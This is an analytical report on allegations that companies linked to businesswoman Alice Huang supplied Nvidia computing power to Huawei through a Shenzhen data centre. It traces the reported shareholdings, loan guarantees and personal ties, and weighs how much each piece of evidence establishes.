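# Tesari's allegation that companies tied to Alice Huang supplied Nvidia computing power to Huawei

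## Who is involved and what CNBC reported

On 12 November 2026 the American business broadcaster CNBC reported that companies linked to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, were connected to the supply of Nvidia computing power to Huawei, Nvidia's main competitor in China. The finding came from Tesari, a private intelligence firm, whose analysts followed a chain of shareholdings from Huang to a data centre in Shenzhen, in southern China. The data centre's main customer was reportedly Huawei Cloud, which rents out computing over the internet. CNBC said it was unclear whether the data centre ever acquired Nvidia chips.

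For the allegation to hold, Alice Huang must have had an interest in a business that both served Huawei and ran on Nvidia hardware. Tesari's work, as CNBC described it, is mostly about the shareholdings, which leaves a large gap in the evidence about the hardware. According to China Money Network's *China Chip Links Deepen Scrutiny of Alice Huang* (2026), a summary of the coverage, the findings "did not establish whether the data center bought or used Nvidia chips".

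### The people and the companies

Nvidia is a California company that makes the leading high-end processors for artificial intelligence. Jensen Huang, 63, founded it in 1993 with Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem and ran it continuously until November 2026. He is its fourth-largest investor, with a stake of about 3.61%, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026).

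Alice Huang appears in company filings as Huang Le. CNA's *Alice Huang, Chinese businesswoman tied to Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that the Chinese financial publication Caixin puts her age at about 42, and that fund-industry records show she previously worked in banking and investment management. In 2019 she sold Osmanthus, a cloud-computing business, to the Chinese gaming company 7Road. 7Road later spun off a Singapore subsidiary, from which the cloud company Megaspeed emerged in 2023. She went on to become Megaspeed's chief executive, and the company says she left in August 2025.

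The Business Times' *Who is Alice Huang* (2026) reported that Megaspeed bought very large numbers of Nvidia processors and that US authorities have scrutinised the purchases. The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* reports that the two knew each other by 2023 and alleges that their rapport eased the shipment of at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. CNBC described a separate link between Alice Huang and the Shenzhen data centre, through Hexi, a Shanghai investment firm in which she held a stake, and then through a data-centre developer. Even reliable evidence that Megaspeed sent chips to China would therefore not show that any of them went to Shenzhen.

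Huawei designs AI chips that compete with Nvidia's and runs a cloud business that needs chips to rent out. Nvidia first named it as a competitor in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in February 2024. Huawei was the only Chinese company listed in several categories, including AI chips and cloud computing for AI, according to Fortune's *Nvidia just indicated perhaps its biggest competitor in China* (2024). By then, US export restrictions had cut China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from as much as 25% to a mid-single-digit percentage. In May 2026, Jensen Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026).

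The rivalry makes the allegation more newsworthy, but it is weak evidence for or against it. A cloud company might well want Nvidia chips because many of its customers write their software for them. But Huawei also has its own chips and a strong commercial reason to fill data centres with those instead.

### A short chronology

The relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang matters to the chip allegation mainly because it is why reporters and investigators were examining her shareholdings.

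- December 2023: the two appear together in public for the first time, according to CNBC's report as relayed by Journal du Net's *Alice Huang était proche du plus important concurrent chinois de Nvidia* (2026). CNBC dates the alleged link to Huawei's computing supply to about the same time.
- 8 November 2026: the New York Times reports that Jensen Huang had an affair with a businesswoman whom US intelligence suspects of being a Chinese spy, which Beijing denies. Jensen Huang apologises that weekend for having been unfaithful to his wife. Both events are in the Associated Press account by Grantham-Philips (2026), *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*.
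- 9 November: Nvidia opens an independent investigation, and its shares fall by nearly 5% before the market opens, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beyond Nvidia* (2026).
- 12 November: Jensen Huang resigns as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect, as Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang resigns from Nvidia after affair scandal*, reported. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, takes over for the interim. CNBC publishes Tesari's findings on the same day.
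- 23 November: Jensen Huang is chief executive again. The date follows from China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report, which has him returning 11 days after he resigned.
- 3 December: Boggs (2026), in *Lawmakers raise new concerns ahead of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, reports fresh national-security questions from members of Congress.

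The timing suggests that CNBC's report did not cause Jensen Huang's resignation, although both came on the same day. The Straits Times carried the resignation at 10 p.m. in Singapore, which is 3 p.m. in Italy. When the Italian broadcaster Sky TG24 relayed CNBC's story at 9.37 that evening, it already called him the former chief executive. Grantham-Philips ties the resignation to reports of affairs. One of the reported affairs, with an executive who answered directly to him, had nothing to do with China. His exit and return are therefore weak evidence about whether Nvidia chips did computing for Huawei.

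### Chips, servers and rented computing power

An AI chip is a processor that carries out an enormous number of simple calculations at the same time. An ordinary computer's main processor handles a few tasks at once and switches quickly between them, which suits office software. Training or running an AI model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and this work can be divided among thousands of small circuits running at the same time. Nvidia's AI chips are called graphics processing units, or GPUs, because the company first made them to draw images on screens.

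Buyers seldom use such chips singly. Manufacturers mount several of them, often eight, in a server, which is a computer that sits in a rack and that people reach over a network. The Reuters report that China Money Network summarised gives a sense of the proportions. One Chinese financing record lists 128 servers at a site in Shanghai with eight graphics processors in each, which makes 1,024 chips. The record values a server at up to $450,000, so the whole batch would come to almost $58 million. (The site is not the Shenzhen one, and the records do not show whether the servers held chips that US rules bar from export to China.)

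A data centre is a building that houses servers and provides the electricity, cooling and network connections they need. One company may own the building, another may own the servers, and a third may use them. Another deal in the same records shows how many parties can come between a chip and its user. An arm of AVIC, a state-backed Chinese aviation and defence group, financed 128 servers worth $57 million and leased them to Century Litong, which leases servers to its own customers. Finding out who used those servers would mean tracing them through the financier and Century Litong, and perhaps through the building's owner as well.

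Renting computing power means paying to use someone else's servers. The customer sends data and instructions over a network, and the servers process them and send back the results. The customer doesn't buy any chips or move them across a border, so there may be no customs records or purchase invoices in the customer's name.

The description of Huawei Cloud as the "main customer" in the Shenzhen case therefore settles little. Huawei Cloud could have rented floor space, power and cooling, and installed its own servers with Huawei chips. It could instead have rented working servers from the data centre's owner, with chips from Nvidia or another company. Huawei could also have brought Nvidia hardware with it. It would then have used Nvidia computing power in a building connected to Alice Huang, but the companies linked to her would have supplied only the building. The full allegation requires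 the data centre's side to have provided the Nvidia computing power, and a customer list cannot show that. A contract specifying the equipment or an inventory of the servers would come much closer.

### How strong a claim CNBC made

Tesari shared its findings only with CNBC, and no outlet had previously reported the connection to Huawei. CNBC also examined documents, so its report does not rest on Tesari's word alone. According to Journal du Net, those documents indicated that companies linked to Alice Huang were linked to the supply of Nvidia computing power to Huawei. Both uses of "linked" are vague. Huang's link to the companies could be a shareholding, a loan or a family tie, and the companies' link to the supply could be anything from operating the servers to owning part of the firm that owned the building.

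Some of the outlets that repeated the story dropped one of the two links. The summary of Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang linked to businesses that worked with Nvidia's Chinese competitor Huawei* (2026) gives her ties to firms that "supplied Nvidia computing power to Huawei", which presents the uncertain step as fact. The headline of il Giornale's *Caso Jensen Huang, spuntano nuovi legami tra Alice e Huawei* (2026) refers to the mystery of Nvidia chips that "ended up in China", which is less specific than saying they went to one customer's data centre. Sky TG24's *Nvidia, media* (2026) describes the benefit as flowing in both directions, first from Huawei to the companies and, a sentence later, from the companies to Huawei. It also raises the question of how much Jensen Huang knew about Alice Huang's close ties to Huawei, which assumes that the ties are close. An indirect stake in a supplier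 to Huawei would be weak evidence of that.

The documents could have pointed to Nvidia computing power even though CNBC remained unsure whether the data centre had any Nvidia chips. A company may agree to provide a given type of computing and then source it elsewhere, or never deliver it. A business plan or loan application may describe hardware that nobody went on to buy. This is a guess at how the two statements fit together, but it is more natural than supposing that CNBC contradicted itself. It leaves the allegation as a lead about a possible supply.

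All the outlets that carried the story relied on CNBC, which relied on Tesari, so their number doesn't strengthen the allegation as independent reporting would. The New York Times later traced nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips to companies linked to Alice Huang, but The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026) lists the locations as Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province, not Shenzhen.

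### Tesari and its interest in the story

Tesari specialises in national-security investigations and sells intelligence research to private companies and the US government, according to Journal du Net and Sky TG24. According to second-hand accounts of the CNBC report, Brian Andersen, speaking for Tesari, said the activity it had found warrants a national-security investigation. Andersen used to work at Homeland Security Investigations, the branch of the US Department of Homeland Security that investigates smuggling, illegal exports and other crimes.

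A former investigator is well placed to judge that something deserves an investigation, but that judgement means only that the known facts raise a question worth answering. It does not mean that anyone broke the law or that the chips existed. US authorities were already looking into Alice Huang's affairs. CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* describes a Justice Department inquiry and a separate, older federal probe into possible breaches of export-control law. Andersen's remark would add a reason to look at Shenzhen in particular.

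Sources differ on the firm's name. Journal du Net, Sky TG24 and il Giornale all write Tesari, while one repost credits a chart of the company network to Sayari. Sayari (2025) describes itself as a "risk intelligence provider" with headquarters in Washington and corporate and trade data from more than 250 jurisdictions. Both names are linked to work for companies and government agencies, so their clients do not help distinguish them. Their products partly do, because Sayari sells data and software that investigators use, whereas accounts of the CNBC report describe Tesari's own analysts doing the investigating.

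Tesari and Sayari are most likely two separate firms, and somebody drew the chart with Sayari's software or from its records. It is also possible that someone confused the two similar names. If the chart was built on Sayari's data, it would rest on company registrations and similar filings, which other people can look up.

A firm like Tesari has a commercial interest in a story of this kind. An exclusive on national television advertises its work to the customers it sells to, and an official investigation that began with its findings would advertise it even better. There is a market for this work, and Sayari says that more than 15 US agencies use its platform for purposes that include export-control investigations. A firm competing for that business benefits more from reporting a striking connection than from reporting that it could trace nothing further, and it can choose which findings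 to give a broadcaster. None of this shows that Tesari slanted its findings, but it is a reason to ask what the analysts looked for and did not find, starting with a purchase record for Nvidia chips in Shenzhen.

Commercial intelligence firms can also be right early. Belfer Center's *Intelligence Outsourcing* describes how the security company Global Guardian was urging its private clients to leave Ukraine 31 days before the Russian invasion of February 2022. The invasion publicly proved that warning right within weeks. Tesari's claim about the Nvidia hardware has had no such public test so far, but its ownership claims can be checked against the Chinese company register, whatever the firm's motives were.

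## Ownership records linking Alice Huang to the Shenzhen data centre

Tesari followed the shareholdings from Hexi, the Shanghai investment firm, down to Shenzhen Yifeng, which owned the data centre. Alice Huang's husband, Kang Wei, founded Hexi in July 2010 after working as a market strategist and then running a fund company, according to Zhou (2026), in *Alice Huang's Rise*. Hexi began by trading shares and later moved into data centres, takeovers of listed companies and mergers of games businesses. Caixin's *和熙私募往事 Alice Huang与康伟的高光与挫折* (2026) likewise describes repeated investments in technology, media and telecoms. Alice Huang reportedly became a co-owner of Hexi in 2016.

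### From Hexi to Shenzhen Yifeng

The dates and percentages in the table come from il Giornale's account of CNBC's report. The Spanish news agency EFE describes the same chain in Calibre800's *REPORTAN QUE LA PRESUNTA ESPIA CHINA DEL CASO NVIDIA TUVO VINCULOS EMPRESARIALES* (2026).

| Step in the chain | Reported dates | Details still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Huang becomes a co-owner of Hexi | 2016 | The size of her share, and when she gave it up, if she did |
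| Hexi acquires 27% of Century Longteng, a data-centre developer | 2021, held until 2024 | Who took over the 27%, and how the other owners divided the remaining 73% |
| Century Longteng holds 50.1% of Shenzhen Yifeng | None | When it acquired the stake, and who held the other 49.9% |
| Huawei Cloud is the data centre's main customer | None | How much of the business it accounted for, and what it rented |

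Alice Huang had an interest in a data centre that served Huawei only if all four things were true at the same time. If she had sold her share of Hexi in 2020, for instance, every row of the table would still be correct, but she would have owned nothing in Shenzhen through Hexi. Based on the reported dates, all four could have been true together only between 2021 and 2024. CNBC dates the alleged supply of Nvidia computing power to around December 2023, which is within that period.

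Reuters' reporting gives some support to Tesari's account that Hexi held a stake in Century Longteng and then gave it up. In *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $349m in AI servers in China, records show* (2026), published by AsiaOne, Reuters cites corporate records showing that two investors used to hold shares in Century Longteng. One was a Shanghai state-backed fund, and the other was an investment company linked to Alice Huang's husband, Kang Wei, and her sister, Huang Yu. Reuters does not link the investment company directly to Alice Huang.

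Huang's own share of Hexi is therefore one of the less well-supported parts of the chain. In *黄乐，和她在国内的千亿算力局*, the Chinese finance columnist Li (2026) writes that she was deeply involved in Hexi in its early years, which could mean that she owned part of the firm or only that she worked there.

Li also gives a different account of how Century Longteng began. According to the column, Century Huatong, a Chinese games company, set it up in the second half of 2021 with Wuxi Feiye Investment, which Li associates with Alice Huang. Li does not list Hexi as a founder. Both accounts could be true if Hexi held its shares through Wuxi Feiye, a common arrangement in Chinese investment deals. In that case, Tesari may have left out Wuxi Feiye for simplicity. Wuxi Feiye and Hexi may instead have been separate shareholders, or one of the accounts may be wrong. Wuxi Feiye's shareholder list would probably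 settle this.

There is less support for Century Longteng's link to the Shenzhen data centre. Li lists the company's large projects in the cities of Wuhu and Yancheng and in Liangshan, a prefecture in Sichuan province, but not a data centre in Shenzhen. The omission is only weak evidence against Tesari, because Li was describing deals with local governments to build new sites, and Century Longteng may have bought into an existing company in Shenzhen. Still, Tesari is the only source for the 50.1% figure and for the description of Huawei Cloud as the main customer. The stake is easy to check in the company register, but Chinese companies do not register their customers, so Tesari must have found Huawei Cloud's name in some other kind of document.

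### How large the stake was

To work out an indirect stake, one multiplies the percentages along the chain. Hexi held 27% of Century Longteng, which held 50.1% of Shenzhen Yifeng:

0.27 × 0.501 = 0.135, or about 13.5%

If Shenzhen Yifeng paid 100 million yuan in dividends, Century Longteng would receive 50.1 million. If Century Longteng passed all of that on to its shareholders, Hexi would receive about 13.5 million.

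Alice Huang's part would be smaller again, because she was only a co-owner of Hexi. The reports do not give her share, so the best one can do is try out some values:

| If Alice Huang owned this much of Hexi | her indirect share of the data centre was |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 6.8% |
| 90% | 12.2% |

So 13.5% is the most she could have owned by this route, and the true figure may have been well below that for two reasons. One is that Wuxi Feiye may have held the 27%, and Hexi may have owned only part of Wuxi Feiye. If Hexi owned half, its indirect share of the data centre would fall to about 6.8%, and Alice Huang may have owned only part of that.

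The other reason is that Hexi managed other people's money. Zhou describes one of its funds, Hexi No. 2, which started in October 2014 with about 53 million yuan. Hexi and an outside businessman put up the money that would bear the first losses, and another Hexi fund put up the rest. If a fund like this held the shares in Century Longteng, most of the profit would have belonged to the fund's investors. Hexi would have earned fees and perhaps part of the gains. It would still have decided how to vote the shares, so its influence could have been larger than its financial interest.

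In *화웨이가 여기서 왜 나와?*, a Korean account of the CNBC report, Kim (2026) writes that Alice Huang holds her interest indirectly through Hexi's layered shareholdings. Kim adds that nobody had yet confirmed a specific illegal act.

### Why 50.1% gives control and 27% may not

Multiplying the ownership percentages along the chain shows who would receive the profits but is a poor guide to who makes the decisions, because voting power does not shrink in the same way.

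In a Chinese limited company, shareholders normally make ordinary decisions, such as choosing directors, by a simple majority of votes. Some major decisions need two thirds, including changes to the company's articles, increases or cuts in its capital, and mergers. Shareholders usually vote in proportion to their share of the capital, although the articles can set a different rule.

With 50.1%, Century Longteng could therefore win any ordinary vote at Shenzhen Yifeng on its own. It could choose the directors, and through them the managers who sign contracts with customers and buy equipment. Changing the articles of association would require both its votes and some from other shareholders.

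Hexi's 27% of Century Longteng was much weaker. The other shareholders held 73% between them, which is enough for an ordinary decision and also for one that needs two thirds. If they agreed with one another, Hexi could not block anything. (Blocking takes more than a third.)

The voting power of a 27% stake depends on how the remaining shares are divided. If, hypothetically, one other shareholder has 51% and another has 22%, the 27% holder never decides a vote, because the majority owner always wins. If the others instead have 40% and 33%, nobody has a majority and any two of the three can outvote the third, so the 27% holder has as much voting power as the 40% holder.

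The first case looks closer to the truth. Li names Century Huatong as a founder of Century Longteng, and AsiaOne reports that Century Huatong now wholly controls the company. The developer also took "Century" from Century Huatong's name, as subsidiaries often do. None of this shows how the shares were split from 2021 to 2024, but that should be possible to find. Century Huatong is listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange, so its annual reports have to name the subsidiaries whose accounts it combines with its own. If they include Century Longteng for those years, Century Huatong controlled the Shenzhen data centre and Hexi was a minority partner.

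A minority partner can still run a business, for example through a shareholder agreement that lets it appoint the directors or veto large purchases, or through a pact with another shareholder to vote together. Control also depends on who keeps the company seal and who serves as legal representative, the officer whose signature binds a Chinese company. Hexi's reported guarantee of the data centre's loans and Kang Wei's senior post at Century Longteng suggest that Hexi was more than a passive investor.

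Century Longteng put up only 10% of the capital of the project company in Liangshan, and local state investors put up the other 90%, according to Li. But Li also says that in these projects local governments provided land and financing, while Alice Huang's side took the rights to operate and supply the sites. If that is right, a shareholder list for Liangshan would show her side as a minor investor and miss its role in running the site. The same could be true in Shenzhen, but nobody has published an operating agreement for that site.

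The Wall Street Journal reported that Alice Huang and her husband, Kang Wei, built a data-centre business together, according to El Financiero's *Alice Huang y su esposo crearon un imperio de centros de datos* (2026). A couple who run a business jointly may not care much which of them holds the shares, so her influence could be greater than her registered stake suggests. Establishing that would require evidence of what she did, such as instructing managers or taking part in negotiations.

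### The separate chain to Megaspeed

Alice Huang is connected to Megaspeed through different companies. She sold one, Osmanthus, to the games company 7Road in 2019, and 7Road's Singapore subsidiary became Megaspeed in 2023.

Unlike the Shenzhen chain, which is a set of shareholdings, this is a history of sales and reorganisations. Selling Osmanthus to 7Road would not in itself have given Alice Huang any part of 7Road's Singapore subsidiary, so she must have acquired her position there separately. Caixin's *黄乐的算力生意 从75美元到29亿美元再到千亿* (2026) reports that she also chaired Megaspeed's board and was one of its main controllers.

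No published record shows Megaspeed owning shares in Hexi, Century Longteng or Shenzhen Yifeng, or any of them owning shares in Megaspeed. The two chains do come close to each other at one company, Shanghai Longrui, which built a very large data centre in Songjiang, a district of Shanghai. Li gives this sequence:

- Hexi and Songjiang's state investors founded Shanghai Longrui. In March 2020 the district signed an agreement with the technology company Tencent for the data centre, with a planned investment of about 45 billion yuan.
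- In the second half of 2020 Century Huatong took control of Shanghai Longrui. It brought in 7Road and another games company, Kingnet, and raised more than 9 billion yuan for the purchase.
- In March 2021 Century Huatong sold 50.1% of Shanghai Longrui to GLP, an investment company, for 4 billion yuan.

(Tencent denies ever having owned or operated the Songjiang project, and told Reuters that others had used its name without permission.)

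The companies are linked, as well as the people. 7Road, which had bought Alice Huang's cloud business, joined a takeover led by Century Huatong of a company that Hexi had helped to found. Century Huatong set up Century Longteng about a year later. Zhou also finds Century Huatong and 7Road among the companies that recur in Hexi's deals, often with the same investors behind them. According to AsiaOne, Century Huatong owns 70% of a company where Alice Huang was once a director.

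The ownership records are fairly good evidence that the people behind these businesses knew one another and invested together, but they don't connect the Shenzhen data centre to Megaspeed's chips. The Shanghai Longrui takeover involved a different site and happened before Century Longteng existed, about three years before 7Road's Singapore subsidiary became Megaspeed. A contract or a shipment between Megaspeed and Century Longteng would be a much more direct connection, but no such record is known.

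### Companies with similar names

Several companies in this story have nearly the same name, so it is easy to attribute one company's owners or equipment to another. The order of a Chinese company name helps a little, since it usually starts with the place of registration, followed by the brand, the line of business and the legal form. "Shanghai" in Shanghai Century Longteng therefore means the company is registered in Shanghai, but it can own a data centre anywhere.

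| Company | Business | Ownership as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Century Huatong | Games, with interests in data centres | Listed company; Tencent holds roughly 10% |
| Shanghai Century Longteng, or Century Longteng for short | Develops data centres; reportedly held 50.1% of Shenzhen Yifeng | Hexi reportedly held 27% from 2021 to 2024; Century Huatong now has full control |
| Century Litong | Rents out servers | Began in 2023 as a subsidiary of Century Longteng; the manufacturer Lettall Electronic owned all of it by mid-2024 |
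| Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing | Formerly investment consulting, now data and cloud services | Alice Huang founded it and left as a shareholder in 2017; Huang Yu reportedly held a majority until January 2026 |
| Wuhu Century Longteng | Owns a data-centre project in Wuhu, in Anhui province | Li traces control to Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing |

Shanghai Century Longteng and Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing are separate companies that share a city and a brand. Only Century Longteng is in Tesari's chain to Shenzhen, but Longteng Intelligent Computing has a closer documented connection to Alice Huang, who founded it. According to Li, it was then called Shanghai Yunxi and gave investment advice. Alice Huang transferred her shares to Huang Yu in 2017, and the company took its present name only in September 2025, so a search for "Longteng" in records from 2021 would not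 have found it. Li says that, according to people familiar with the matter, Alice Huang remained the real controller after the transfer. If Huang Yu gave up her majority in January 2026, it is also unclear who has controlled the company since then.

Wuhu Century Longteng may have started as a branch of Century Longteng, but a company can keep its old brand after a sale, so the shared name is weak evidence of who owns it now. Li says the shares in the Wuhu project changed hands several times and ended up with Longteng Intelligent Computing. Li suspects that Alice Huang now controls the project.

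Lettall Electronic invested in Century Litong in 2023 and owned all of it by mid-2024, according to The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026), which carries the same Reuters report. The server leases that Reuters found for Century Litong date from May to December 2024, so for most of that period Century Litong no longer belonged to Century Longteng or Hexi. Its servers are therefore weak evidence of what Century Longteng's Shenzhen data centre contained.

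Eastmoney's *世纪恒通等成立新公司 含AI及云计算相关业务* (July 2026) reported that Century Hengtong had helped to set up an AI and cloud-computing business. Century Hengtong has nothing to do with the case, but its Chinese name differs from Century Huatong's by a single character. Chinese names are easier to confuse in the Latin alphabet, because many different characters are spelled the same way. The 50.1% of Shanghai Longrui that Century Huatong sold to GLP is also unrelated to the 50.1% of Shenzhen Yifeng that Century Longteng reportedly held.

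### What Chinese company registers contain

Every company in China registers with the government's market regulator, which publishes the main details on a national website. For a limited company, these include its founding date, registered capital, line of business, directors, legal representative and shareholders. A record of changes also shows when shareholders joined or left. Each company has an 18-character code that stays the same when its name changes, so a reader could use the code to trace Shanghai Yunxi through its renaming.

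Commercial services copy and link these records. The report on Century Hengtong, for example, came from the app Qichacha, which announced the new company, listed its planned business and traced its owners through the layers of shareholders above it. Tesari would mostly have had to do the same kind of tracing for the Shenzhen chain.

Anyone who reads Chinese could repeat the work. The steps would be roughly these:

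1. Find Shenzhen Yifeng by its Chinese name and note its code. Look in the record of changes for the dates on which Century Longteng became a shareholder and, if it has left, when.
2. Do the same for Century Longteng. This should reveal whether Hexi or Wuxi Feiye held the 27%, and how much Century Huatong had.
3. Look up the shareholders of that investor, and of any company above it, until only people are left. If Huang Le, the name Alice Huang uses in filings, is among them, note her percentage in each year from 2021 to 2024.
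4. Multiply the percentages for a single date.

Most of the ownership gaps in the table of the chain would then disappear. The one difficulty is confirming that a name refers to the right person, because Chinese names are short, many people share them, and the public record does not include identity numbers. A Huang Le who owns part of a Shanghai investment firm with Kang Wei is very probably Alice Huang, but finding the name alone in a director listing from another province would not be enough to identify her.

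The record also doesn't extend to Hong Kong or Singapore, which have their own company registers and rules about what the public can see. Both places are relevant to Alice Huang because Megaspeed is a Singapore company and she has had business connections in Hong Kong, the subject of The Star's *Just how deep do Alice Huang’s Hong Kong business links run* (2026).

### What the registers miss

A registered shareholder may be a nominee, who holds shares in their own name on behalf of somebody else, usually under a private contract. That other person may have paid for the shares or may decide how to vote them. Chinese courts generally treat such contracts as binding between the people who signed them, but the register lists only the nominee. It also omits side agreements about voting or the division of profits.

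According to Li's column, Shanghai Kezhan, a company that supplied equipment to data centres, was registered in February 2023 with a firm called Beihai Ruibo as its shareholder. Li writes that several people familiar with the matter told Caixin that Alice Huang was the real controller. About a year after the registration, a company that Li says she controlled invested 10 million yuan in Shanghai Kezhan. Li adds that another of her companies took over Beihai Ruibo completely in 2025. On this account, the register would have shown a clear link to her in 2025 but none in 2023.

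The later purchases do not prove that she was in control from the start. Investors often buy into a supplier after doing business with it. The claim about 2023 also depends on unnamed people. Reuters could not reach Alice Huang, Huang Yu or Kang Wei for comment on its own report about the family's companies.

A better-documented example comes from Hexi's own history, although it dates from before Alice Huang reportedly became a co-owner and concerns shares in a listed company. According to Zhou, China's securities regulator found that between November 2014 and August 2015 Hexi had raised more than 1.8 billion yuan and traded one company's shares through several accounts. Some of the money came through swaps, in which a broker provides most of the funds and the client takes the gains or losses. In one swap, Hexi's fund put up 50 million yuan and obtained another 150 million from CITIC Securities,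 and Hexi sent the broker its trading instructions. Together the accounts held more than 5% of the company for four months, peaking at 8.3% on 30 March 2015. Hexi did not make the disclosures that the law requires above 5%.

The regulator could add up those holdings because it had access to the accounts and the orders, which journalists and private intelligence firms usually don't have. Hidden arrangements of this sort could make Alice Huang's interest in the Shenzhen data centre larger or smaller than the register suggests. It would be smaller, for example, if Hexi held some of its 27% for an outside investor.

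The most helpful information would be the identity of the companies' beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately own or control them. China has required companies to report these owners to the authorities since November 2024. Government agencies and banks can consult the reports, but the public cannot. Existing companies had until November 2025 to file, and Hexi had given up its stake in Century Longteng by then.

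## Loans and personal ties around the data centres

Hexi reportedly guaranteed the loans that paid for the Shenzhen data centre and owned part of its parent company. The EFE report in Calibre800 and il Giornale both attribute the claim about the guarantee to CNBC, but neither names the lender or gives the amount or the date. If the claim is right, Hexi promised to pay another company's debts, which shareholders do not normally have to do.

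### How a loan guarantee works

A data-centre company has large bills to pay before it earns anything. Banks hesitate to lend to a new company with few assets, so they often ask someone richer to promise repayment. In this case the borrower was presumably Shenzhen Yifeng, and the arrangement would have worked roughly like this:

1. The bank lends money to Shenzhen Yifeng, and Hexi signs a separate contract with the bank.
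2. Shenzhen Yifeng repays the loan out of what its customers pay. As long as it keeps up, Hexi pays nothing.
3. If Shenzhen Yifeng stops paying, the bank can claim the debt from Hexi, usually with interest and costs.
4. Hexi can then try to recover the money from Shenzhen Yifeng, which by that point may have little left.

Chinese law allows two kinds of loan guarantee. Under a general guarantee, the bank must take the borrower to court and try to seize its assets before it can collect from the guarantor. Under joint and several liability, which banks usually insist on, the bank can demand the money from the guarantor as soon as the borrower misses a payment.

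Suppose the loan was 1 billion yuan. Shenzhen Yifeng repays 600 million and then fails, and the bank recovers 150 million by selling the company's equipment. Hexi owes the remaining 250 million because it guaranteed the whole loan. If it had only held shares, it would have lost only what it paid for them.

The guarantee's value as evidence beyond the ownership records depends on how much of the debt it covered. Investors in a joint project often guarantee its loans in proportion to their stakes. Hexi's indirect stake was about 13.5%, so on that basis it would have been liable for at most 135 million of the 1 billion yuan, and the guarantee would add little to the evidence from the shareholdings. A guarantee of the full amount would add much more, because Hexi would have carried the whole risk of default in return for less than a seventh of the profits. Few passive investors would accept that,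 so one would suspect that Hexi was also getting a fee, a say in running the site or a larger interest than the register shows.

By comparison, Lettall Electronic guaranteed the equipment leases of its server-rental subsidiary, Century Litong, according to The Korea Times. Once Lettall owned all of Century Litong, any profit the guarantees protected was Lettall's own. The obvious guarantor in Shenzhen would have been Century Longteng, the majority owner, or Century Huatong if it controlled Century Longteng. Either may have given a guarantee alongside Hexi's. Century Huatong has to disclose guarantees for its subsidiaries in its annual reports, so those would be a good place to check for one.

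Hexi should also have a record of approving the guarantee. Before a Chinese company guarantees someone else's debt, its board or shareholders must approve the guarantee, depending on its articles of association. If Hexi's shareholders voted on it while Alice Huang was one of them, the resolution would show whether she voted in favour. That would be better evidence of her involvement than the size of her stake.

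A careful guarantor also asks who will be paying the borrower, so Hexi had a strong reason to know about Huawei Cloud, whose payments would have covered much of the loan. It had less reason to care which company made the processors, unless the loan was used to buy them.

### Whether the guarantee outlasted Hexi's exit

Hexi gave up its stake in Century Longteng in 2024, but selling shares does not cancel a loan guarantee. The guarantee is a contract with the lender, who must agree to end it early. Sellers usually try to arrange this as part of the sale, because they don't want to be liable for the debts of a company they no longer have a say in. The buyer may offer its own guarantee, or the company may repay the old loan with a new one.

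The accounts of CNBC's report do not mention a release. Without one, Hexi could have stayed liable for years. If the loan dated from 2022 and ran for ten years, the last payment would fall due in 2032, and the bank would have six more months to make its claim unless the contract set another period. Hexi would then still have a financial interest in the data centre's success long after it was no longer listed as a shareholder. Alice Huang would share that interest only if she still owned part of Hexi.

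Outsiders would find this hard to check. China's central bank keeps credit reports on companies, which normally include guarantees, but they need the company's permission to read them. The central-bank registry that Reuters searched for server financing is open to the public, but it covers assets that secure a debt, so a simple promise to pay need not appear there.

Calibre800 reports that people from Alice Huang's business circle stayed connected with the site after Hexi's exit, but it names only her husband, Kang Wei. It says he held a post at Century Longteng from 2022 and was present when the agreement with Huawei was signed. The post began before the exit and the signing is undated, so neither shows what he was doing after 2024. He may have kept the post, but Century Huatong has since taken full control of Century Longteng, and new owners often replace senior staff. The company register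 should show whether he stayed.

### Kang Wei and the agreement with Huawei

According to Zhou, before founding Hexi, Kang Wei came second in a Chinese ranking of stock-market strategists in 2004 and became general manager of a fund company at 33. The money it managed grew from 1.6 billion yuan to 30 billion in less than a year. In a 2009 interview, he summed up his approach to investing as "never gamble".

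Kang and his associates gained control of Phicomm, a maker of internet routers, in February 2017, according to Diário do Centro do Mundo's *Quem é o marido de Alice Huang* (2026). About a million investors lost almost $2 billion in a fraud linked to the company, and its founder received a life sentence. Kang was not convicted. About a year after the takeover, regulators fined him and Hexi nearly $3 million, probably over the undisclosed share trading of 2014 and 2015. According to Zhou, regulators also held him responsible for a disclosure violation in 2025 and, in 2026, for deals between related companies made without the required review and disclosure.

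*Fraudes, processos e data centers* (Wee, Mozur and Wu, 2026), a New York Times profile, describes a skilled financier who repeatedly tested the limits of Chinese securities law. Given that history, public filings may omit some loans and guarantees around Hexi, but the history is not evidence of which chips a data centre in Shenzhen used.

According to Calibre800, Kang joined the *dirección* of Century Longteng in 2022. The Spanish word can mean the management or, more loosely, the board. In either position he would almost certainly have known the main customer of a data centre that Century Longteng controlled. The post also gave him more direct influence over the site than Hexi's minority stake did.

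He also reportedly attended the signing of the agreement with Huawei, but the accounts of CNBC's report do not give the agreement's date or terms. If he attended as one of Century Longteng's leaders, the signing was in 2022 or later, but he could have attended earlier as the founder of Hexi. It is therefore unclear whether the signing came before or after the alleged supply of Nvidia computing power around December 2023.

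The type of agreement also matters. Chinese companies often hold ceremonies for framework agreements, in which the two sides announce plans to work together and leave quantities and prices for later. A framework agreement would be poor evidence of what Huawei eventually received, but a service contract would normally specify what it was renting.

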